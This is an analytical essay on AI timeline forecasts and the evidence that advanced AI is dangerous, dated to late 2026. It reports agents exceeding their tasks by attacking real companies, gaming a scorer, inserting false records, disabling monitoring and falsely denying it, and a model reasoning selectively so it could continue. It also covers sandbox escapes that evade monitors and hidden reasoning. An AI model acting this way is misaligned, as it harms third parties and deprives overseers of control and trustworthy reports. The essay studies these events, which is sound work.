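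The feedback comes in through R, because better AI does more of the research. If R rises by a factor of g each time S doubles, then:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^β / g

Suppose g is 1.5 and the first doubling takes a year. With β at 0.43, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Ten doublings, which make the software about 1,000 times as efficient, take six and a half years, and S mathematically becomes infinite after ten years. With β at 0.85, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, and the same ten doublings take 26 years. AI helps research by the same factor in both cases, so even a perfect measurement of how much AI speeds up research today wouldn't show whether an explosion will follow.

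In Kwa's full model, research speeds up as AI automates a growing share of the tasks, and people spend their time on the rest. He made several cautious assumptions, including that AI never fully automates the research. The median simulation still reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours, calls its inputs educated guesses, and says that testing it on earlier years probably isn't feasible, because AI did hardly any AI research before 2025. Every model of this kind has that testing problem, because it forecasts the effect of AI speeding up AI research, and the historical data don't include that feedback.

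### AI 2027

Early dated forecasts mostly left out the feedback and were based on when computers would match the human brain's processing power. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that this would bring human-level AI by 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Later models added automated research. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes one such model, by the researcher Tom Davidson, which originally predicted AGI in 2040 but with newer data predicts it in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

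The best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), was published on 3 April 2025. It called it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written an earlier scenario in 2021. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander says the earlier scenario could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. Alexander isn't a neutral judge, because he rewrote *AI 2027* to make it more engaging, but the earlier scenario's record is one reason people took *AI 2027* seriously.

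In the story, AI speeds up software progress at a leading American company, "OpenBrain", by 50% in early 2026. A year later, AI is close to doing all of the company's coding, and China steals the leading model. AI then improves itself, going from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. Staff find signs that it is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they don't slow down, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other they slow down for a few months, which is enough to prevent the catastrophe.

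Eli Lifland, one of the authors, told Filan (2026) on the podcast AXRP that they meant the broad course of events to be roughly what they thought most likely, and knew that many details were improbable. They didn't just choose the most likely event for each month, because that would make the story too calm. It would leave out any event with a 3% chance each month, although such an event has a 67% chance of happening at least once in three years.

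The story used some of the numerical forecasts published with it, such as those for computing power, almost directly. But Lifland said the timing forecasts were less closely connected to it. The team finished them late, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so these forecasts mainly explained the authors' reasoning. Readers who took the story's dates for the output of a model overestimated the support for them.

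The simpler of the two timing models worked like this:

1. Start from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. The model used the version for 80% reliability, set at 15 minutes in 2025 and doubling every 4.5 months.
2. Choose the horizon at which AI becomes a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland chose ten years of human work. Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on the forecast with him, chose a month and a half.
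3. Choose the shape of the curve. One option keeps the doubling time constant. The other, which the authors call superexponential, makes each doubling take 10% less time than the last.
4. Bring the date forward to allow for AI speeding up research along the way.
5. Repeat with many randomly drawn values and report the spread of dates.

The choice of curve matters a great deal. Counting 167 working hours to a month and leaving out the speed-up in step 4, the median inputs give these waiting times:

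| Horizon needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| A month and a half | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinitely long | never | 45 months |

Lifland's threshold was 80 times Jurkovic's. A trend with a constant doubling time would reach the higher threshold more than two years after the lower one, but a trend with a shrinking doubling time would reach it less than eight months after.

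### titotal's critique

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by titotal, a computational physicist, mainly criticizes the bottom right-hand corner of that table. It points out that the superexponential curve reaches infinity after 45 months wherever it starts, even if AI could only manage tasks that take a person a nanosecond. AI 2027 had given this curve about a 40% chance of being right, and had treated the 10% by which each doubling time shrinks as exactly known.

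titotal found other problems in the code and the write-up:

- The "exponential" version also accelerated, because the research speed-up in step 4 applied to every version.
- Run backwards, the model implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's effect on the pace over that period was between 3% and 30%.
- The second timing model supposedly began by fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. The simulation never used that fit, and ran on dates the forecasters had chosen themselves.
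- A graph that the authors shared as their prediction didn't come from the model.

titotal then drew six curves, each of which arguably fits METR's data if you accept a plausible reason for ignoring some of the points. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

AI Futures Project accepted much of this criticism and paid titotal $500. Its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that one bug titotal found had made the median date nine months earlier. The group fixed everything that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had raised, and made a few improvements of its own. Using Lifland's inputs, these changes moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The group also agreed that many different lines fit the data, but argued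 that people have to make plans that depend on AI's arrival anyway, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone.

They still defend the superexponential curve and now think they gave it too little weight. Their main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the curve must eventually shoot upwards if such an AI is possible. They add that very long tasks all rely on the same planning skills, so extending the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than extending it from one minute to two.

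This is a reasonable argument that the curve will bend, but it doesn't show when or how sharply, and the date depends on both. titotal notes that on the original curve, AI goes from tasks that take 1,000 working years to tasks that take 10,000 in about five weeks, not counting any help from AI with the research. Nobody has explained what would cause that. Kwa later found that in the model that followed, changing a single input that controls the bend could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

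### How the dates moved

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. The second ends when AI matches the best human researcher's taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In the third, AI improves itself without human help. Experiments need scarce computing power, so faster coding eventually stops helping much. The later stages therefore depend largely on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

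With Lifland's median inputs, if research taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last, as in the fading example above. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. So even in the model from the group best known for predicting an explosion, research taste alone usually doesn't produce one, although growth in computing power can still lead to superintelligence.

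Newspapers reported in early 2026 that the authors had postponed their 2027 prediction. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) replies that 2027 was the year they had thought most likely, not the year by which they gave AGI a 50% chance. A forecast with a long tail can peak in 2027 and still have its median years later. The median dates, for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all thinking tasks, were:

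| When they gave the date | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their AGI dates also moved about a year and a half earlier. They had added new models and METR's revised data, and had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5.

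A further revision in mid-2026 brought the dates slightly closer and changed the method. The AI Futures Project now relies mostly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and gives less weight to time horizons and revenue. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, its doubling time at five months, and the level needed for an Automated Coder at 20:

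log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That points to the first half of 2028. But METR's second trial with programmers suggested an uplift closer to 1.2, and starting from that figure, the wait is 33 months. Kokotajlo based the five-month doubling time partly on surveys of Anthropic staff, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The 1.25 is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the 4 is a geometric mean, so they aren't strictly comparable. METR has also found that such self-reports can be badly wrong.

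### Learning or guessing

Forecasts should change in response to new evidence. A forecaster whose dates only ever moved later would be making a mistake, because they could predict the next delay and allow for it now. Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their dates both earlier and later and published their reasons. Their April 2026 change followed from new measurements.

The December 2025 change is harder to defend as a response to new evidence about AI. With Lifland's median inputs, the new model gave a date five years later than the superexponential version of the old one. Only about seven months of that came from AI scoring lower than expected on METR's tests. Most of the rest came from modelling automated research differently, partly by adding diminishing returns that the authors had accidentally left out. They were mostly learning about their own model, which means the original date had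 very little support.

Some inputs still depend almost entirely on the forecaster's judgment. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant four-month doubling time, that change alone moves the forecast date six months earlier. Although Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model and work together every day, their AGI dates were four years apart in January 2026. When a reader pointed out that the gap had not narrowed by mid-2026, Lifland agreed in the comments under the AI Futures Project's post that this was somewhat concerning.

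Kokotajlo was encouraged that estimates based on uplift, time horizons and revenue gave nearly the same date. These estimates would support one another more strongly if different people had chosen the inputs for each. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but may have been unconsciously biased. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he chose his inputs.

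The ranges show the uncertainty in these forecasts better than the medians do. In December 2025 Lifland gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085. His median moved by less than two years in April, a very small change compared with that range. A forecast this wide supports preparing for AGI by 2030, but it gives no good reason to plan around any particular year.

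The newer forecasts will also be harder to prove wrong. Since mid-2026, they have described what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slow AI down and a predicted date passes, the forecasters can fairly say their condition wasn't met.

### The story so far

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put real progress at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, and the mid-2026 revision put it at 70% to 90%. The AI Futures Project says that AI's help with research in late 2025 was about what the scenario had assumed for early 2025. It says it set that starting value too high because METR's first trial with programmers hadn't yet come out.

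| In the scenario | By December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Early 2026: AI speeds up the leading company's software progress by half | METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has about doubled in pace, largely because of AI; DeepMind has detected no acceleration |
| Mid-2026: China merges its AI projects and gives priority to buying chips | The authors found no sign of this by mid-2026 |
| Mid-2026: Chinese models are about six months behind | Versions of the authors' analysis put the gap at four or seven months |
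| Mid-2026: the leading company can withstand criminal gangs and disgruntled staff | The authors think neither Anthropic nor OpenAI deserves this rating, given what AI agents can now do |
| Early 2027: AI nearly automates coding, and China steals the leading model | Not yet due |

The authors call public concern about AI their biggest error, as the survey they had chosen to track it showed no increase.

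At 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, the 20 months since publication correspond to 14 to 18 months of the story, so the real world has reached the story's summer or autumn of 2026. All the alarming events in *AI 2027* come later. In *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, a comment on LessWrong, a reader mostly accepts the story until an AI called Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress, and notes that the scenario's authors say they are less certain about what happens after 2026. The scenario's success so far is good evidence that its authors understand how coding agents are improving, but it provides hardly any evidence about an intelligence explosion, because someone who expected fast progress without one would have predicted nearly the same 20 months.

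### How likely is an acceleration?

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters about an acceleration in AI progress. An acceleration meant that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which is three times the earlier pace. Effective compute combines computing power and better methods into one number. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its methods need half as much computing power for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

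METR reports that the experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI could outdo human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. So the two groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would reach that level, and testing AI on month-long projects could resolve much of their disagreement about acceleration.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. The questions covered events such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, or a doubling or halving of the world's energy use in one year. The experts' median estimates were above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. The exact percentages mean little, because there were only 18 participants and some of their estimates differed by orders of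 magnitude. But the same pattern appeared in the Institute's 2022 tournament, which had far more participants.

A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. That estimate covers one company and uses a different measure, so it can't be used to answer the question, but a doubling would fall short of the threshold.

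In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Ege Erdil, who has long expected a slower path to AGI, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. In earlier writing he argued that research needs experiments as well as ideas, so a company with millions of AI researchers would soon run short of chips to test their ideas. In the equation, each further addition of AI would raise R by less.

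A 20% chance within about two years is high for someone on the slower side of the argument. Erdil's and Kokotajlo's median dates still differ by about a decade, but neither thinks an explosion this decade is too unlikely to plan for.

### The same test for a hopeful scenario

Predictions of abundance often rest on the same feedback. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes what could go right after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. He thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. His central prediction is that AI would then compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten.

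Some of these predictions can be checked. Amodei writes that reductions of 95% or more in both cancer deaths and new cases seem possible. Cancer kills nearly ten million people a year, so annual deaths would have to fall below about 500,000. He also expects reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, which health agencies could confirm from their records. But he gives no probability, and the five to ten years begin only when powerful AI arrives, so cancer still being common in 2036 would not by itself prove him wrong.

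Some of the claims couldn't be confirmed in the period he gives. He suggests that the human lifespan could double to about 150 years. Even if the necessary drugs existed within a decade, nobody would have reached 150 by then. His hopes for democracy and for work that feels meaningful are visions, as he partly acknowledges. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy, and says people would have to fight for that outcome.

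A century of progress in ten years is a tenfold speed-up, so even if AI did everything else instantly, the steps it couldn't speed up would have to make up no more than a tenth of the time medical progress takes now. Clinical trials of a new drug commonly take six years or more. Amodei lists slow experiments, missing data and human institutions as limits on what intelligence can do, but he argues that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work, and that regulators approved the COVID-19 vaccines within months. That is a good reason to expect shorter trials for very effective drugs, but it doesn't show that nine-tenths of the delay would disappear, least of all for treatments meant to prevent diseases that take decades to develop.

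Amodei's essay would be a forecast if it made predictions such as a 50% chance of fewer than 500,000 cancer deaths worldwide in 2040. *AI 2027* has faults, but it includes dates and code that critics could check for mistakes.

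## What evidence there is that advanced AI would be dangerous

In *AI 2027*, nearly everyone dies because an AI has goals of its own and people are in its way. The timing models are not evidence for that part of the story. AI could become superintelligent by the forecast date and still do what people ask, so the claim that very capable AI would be dangerous needs separate support. For decades that support was almost entirely theoretical. Since July 2026 there has also been a public record of AI agents breaking into the computers of companies that nobody had asked them to attack.

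### The argument from goals

The theoretical case goes roughly like this:

1. Developers are building AI that pursues goals. A system that can run a project for days has to make plans, notice when they fail and try something else, and customers pay for exactly that.
2. Training doesn't guarantee that the goals are the intended ones. It strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and several different goals can produce the same behaviour. A model that aims to write correct programs and a model that aims to pass the tests look identical until the tests have a loophole.
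3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and access, and harder to reach once somebody has switched the system off. Systems with very different goals would therefore all have reason to gather resources and keep running. Nick Bostrom called this instrumental convergence.
4. People who might switch the system off or retrain it are then an obstacle to it.
5. If the system is far more capable than people are, it wins.

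Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI defend a version of this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to a chapter-by-chapter summary by S.K., a LessWrong commenter, the book argues that an AI's goals will at best correlate with what training rewarded, and are unlikely to fit with human flourishing. It also argues that people would die as a side effect of whatever the AI is doing, even if the AI doesn't hate anybody.

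Step 1 already describes products on sale, and researchers can check step 2 on existing models. Step 3 depends heavily on the kind of goal the AI has. An AI that has to book a train ticket does not need a second data centre, and it has no reason to keep running once it has the ticket. The argument works best for goals that are open-ended and last beyond a single task, and steps 1 and 2 do not show that training produces such goals.

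### Is the argument testable?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three founders of the AI company Mechanize, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers no evidence. They ask for a theory of training that makes predictions about existing models, not for direct evidence from an unfriendly superintelligence. As they read it, the book treats friendly behaviour as role-play and unfriendly behaviour as confirmation, so no observation could count against its argument. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office means to poison everyone, which is logically possible but which nobody should believe without specific evidence.

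Barnett and colleagues also dispute step 2 directly. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected humans for survival and reproduction but produced creatures that love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could adjust only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain. Training adjusts all of a model's internal numbers, which should tie its behaviour much more closely to what developers reward. They think upbringing is a better comparison, since a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too.

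Finally, Barnett and colleagues dispute Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that people get only one try at making superintelligence safe, because one that wanted to kill everyone would succeed. They instead expect a long middle period in which AI can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and in which companies keep finding and fixing faults, as they have since the first GPT models.

One commenter under a copy of the essay answered that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that a structural argument can be right before the event it describes has happened. S.K. adds that no existing model could survive without people, so a takeover attempt would gain it nothing. If that is correct, both sides expect weak models not to attempt a takeover, so the absence of attempts by these models doesn't favour either side.

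The commenter is right about structural arguments in general, since an engineer can show that a bridge will collapse under a certain load without waiting for it to fall. But the engineer relies on thousands of measurements of steel, and no comparable measurements exist for the goals of AI systems. Barnett and colleagues are right that the book's near-certainty needs more than a plausible chain of steps. They are less convincing when they say that Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, such as models that blackmail people in tests or cheat at programming, show human failings rather than alien ones. As another commenter pointed out, a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too.

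### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began running a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents at once. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and by 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and reached some of its private databases and code.

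Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing these events from about 1,300 transcripts (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Two of the researchers work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest ran on the publicly available model GPT-5.6 Sol, but with its hacking safeguards turned off for the test.

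The trouble began with tasks that had no solution. The benchmark's creators estimate that nobody can break into 30% to 40% of its target programs in the way the instructions require. Agents with such tasks looked for another way to get a pass, and many hoped that data held by Hugging Face would reveal how the scoring worked. The investigators examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, counting every motive that each one expressed:

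| Motive expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scoring program or get access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or other agents' records in private data | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Help the other agents | 21 |

An AI model did this sorting, and the investigators had no time to check it in detail. "Motive" is also shorthand for patterns in what the agents wrote and did.

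The agents didn't need the attack to get a perfect score. They had already worked out answers that would have earned one, but they wrongly assumed that OpenAI's scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify them.

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real person for access to data because it considered this manipulation. No agent alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six cases in which one considered it. Agents inserted false records in at least 96 transcripts. These insertions were small experiments, and where the agents explained the purpose, it was to fool the scoring program. The investigators found frequent attempts to get around automated security checks but only rare, weak signs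 of agents hiding their actions from people.

They warn that this account could be wrong. There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model had joined the attack. They can't rule out that it misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI also didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is the question that matters most for the debate over catastrophe.

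### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure led other companies to search their own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three cases, and the company reported a fourth in September. All four happened during hacking exercises in which Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

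- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Claude used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts, then stopped once it concluded that they were real.
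- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic described these cases as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had decided that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote.

Anthropic's researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the transcript after editing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm but otherwise behaved much as before. It stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the earlier transcript were much more likely to judge it real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and describes this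 behavior as biased reasoning and recklessness.

The other models did better in some respects. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often. The research model stopped, but that may have been luck, since it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode.

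Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. It scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic was assessing its own product, though it has been unusually critical of itself, and METR has agreed to investigate independently.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests leading models, had an incident during one of its own hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task required.

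OpenAI has published the longest list. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by 16 October the company had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers two more, disclosed by OpenAI on 20 October, which deserve particular attention because the agents weakened the company's safety monitoring. In both cases, the agents treated routine instructions as permission to do this, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI thinks this could be harmless over-persistence but admits that it has no satisfying explanation.

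### Reckless behaviour or lasting goals?

The incidents are good evidence for step 2. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill, but hundreds of agents pursued a passing score instead, even when they recognised that their methods were out of bounds. The incidents also give some support to step 3. Two-thirds of the sampled attackers were interested in infrastructure or login details in general, which would be useful for many purposes.

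Some agents' behavior was evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation. Several ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the other agents. One hesitated to give up its large remaining budget, then went ahead. This doesn't contradict the theory that advanced AI would try to preserve itself, since those agents mostly thought they could no longer pass.

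There is also no good evidence of goals that outlast a task. Anthropic's models pursued nothing beyond the exercises they were given, and in some cases they tried to stop. The OpenAI agents helped one another at some disadvantage to themselves, though one OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained them to collaborate in certain cases. Their project also continued after some of the agents had stopped running. The agent that set up the main message board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a bigger budget, which then organised hundreds of others. A group of short-lived agents can evidently keep a project going for days, so the lack of long-term goals in each agent is less reassuring than it sounds.

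Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and was speaking only for himself, argues that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) says the main things missing were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. That description is fair, but the missing parts are step 4 and most of step 5. The incident shows that agents can organise a large attack, but not whether any would want to use that ability against humanity.

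The July attack also does little to settle the argument between Yudkowsky and Barnett. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended work, as one of the most plausible future risks. Yudkowsky and Soares had cited models that cheat as a sign of worse to come. Both can say they expected something like the attack, though its scale seems to have surprised people on every side. One of the investigators called it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

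The trend in newer models would be more informative, because Barnett and colleagues expect trial and error to work. So far the results are mixed:

- Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.
- The security company Gray Swan measured reward hacking in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, while some models from other companies were above 10%.
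- AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

Companies can apparently reduce a fault once they know about it. But Anthropic's tests before release had not shown how badly Mythos 5 would behave, and a rate of 30% is still alarming for a severely harmful action. Simulations may also overstate or understate the danger. The newer Claude models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

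### A familiar security problem

Many security specialists explain the same events without any theory of AI goals. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the incidents so far "have generally been security incidents". He doesn't predict the future, and he thinks alignment is much harder than his own work. But he argues that if the immediate danger is agents accessing systems they shouldn't, better security is the more achievable first step.

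The record supports him. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. After its own incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. None of these measures required solving alignment, and AISI resumed most of its work about two months later.

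But existing security practices developed in response to human attackers, who are few and have to rest. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, told Hall that a group of 10,000 motivated and capable agents will eventually find a way in. Ordinary controls also have to work every time, and two of the best-funded AI companies and a specialist government institute all had failures within a few months. The familiar measures are worth taking, but whether they would work against much more capable systems depends partly on whether people can still see what those systems are doing.

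### Whether people would notice

Companies usually monitor an AI agent with a second AI model, which checks the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported on 2 December 2026 that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected in May.

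The first of these properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. AISI tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models could only solve problems that would take such a student about six minutes. A model that can do that much reasoning without writing it down could also plan something harmful that way, though AISI tested only mathematics.

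Newer models are also better at leaving a specified subject out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to. They still have difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words, and AISI has no figures on how often models leave subjects out in ordinary use.

In a third experiment, AISI had models try to leave a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try:

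share of all runs = (1 − 0.64) × 0.45 ≈ 16%

The 45% figure is the better measure of what the model could do, while the 16% figure better reflects what it did when asked. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions. A newer model, whose developer AISI doesn't name, scored 32%, so the trend isn't steady. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

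Tests of behaviour are becoming less reliable too. In one pre-release test by AISI, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model may behave better when it suspects a test, so low rates of cheating are harder to interpret. Reading a model's reasoning doesn't always help. When Anthropic ran its new after-the-fact monitors on the July incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. The company's live monitors did reliably catch that kind of behaviour.

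These findings are the strongest evidence against Barnett and colleagues' argument. Fixing faults one version at a time works only if people can find the faults, and that is getting harder as the models improve. It is still possible, though, and people discovered every incident described above.

### A denial from 2025

El Louadi argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025) that 60 years after Good's essay, nobody had observed any of the three things the extinction argument requires: sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness and lethal misalignment that nobody can fix. El Louadi also argued that talk of extinction mainly distracts people from surveillance, job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies.

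AI is not known to have improved itself without human help, but it does far more AI research than it used to. AISI's leaders cited figures from Anthropic in a letter to the British prime minister on 30 November 2026, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. In August, Claude did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic has not recorded a case of AI developing a new model entirely by itself.

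El Louadi's supporting evidence was weak even in 2025. One graph has a smooth line labelled as the observed fall in loss, but El Louadi calculated that line from the growth in computing power, using a formula that assumes smooth progress, so it could not have shown a sudden change. Another graph shows yearly gains on the MMLU exam shrinking from 16.1 points to 3.6 while spending rose sharply. The gains shrank because scores were nearing the exam's maximum, so they are not a sign that research is running out of results.

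Later evidence has weakened the claim about strategic awareness the most. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) notes that AISI's December 2025 report found no evidence of models deliberately underperforming or copying themselves unless researchers prompted them. Seven months after that report, agents were planning around how they thought a scorer would judge them, dividing up the work and recruiting volunteers. This is strategic behaviour by any ordinary standard, even though it was aimed at a test score.

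Nobody has observed lethal misalignment, and no incident described here comes close to it. El Louadi was right to separate existing harms from possible ones. But a list of things that haven't happened yet is a poor guide to a technology that changes this quickly, and part of El Louadi's list was out of date in less than a year.

### People who mean harm

An AI that does exactly what its user wants is still dangerous if the user wants to hurt people. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call this misuse and distinguish it from misalignment. Evidence of misuse doesn't depend on assumptions about what AI systems want, and the problem gets worse as the systems become more obedient.

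The strongest evidence is for hacking. In September 2025, attackers linked to China used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic* reports that 80% to 90% of the work was done without direct human control, though only a handful of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. Both Astra models took control of their target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

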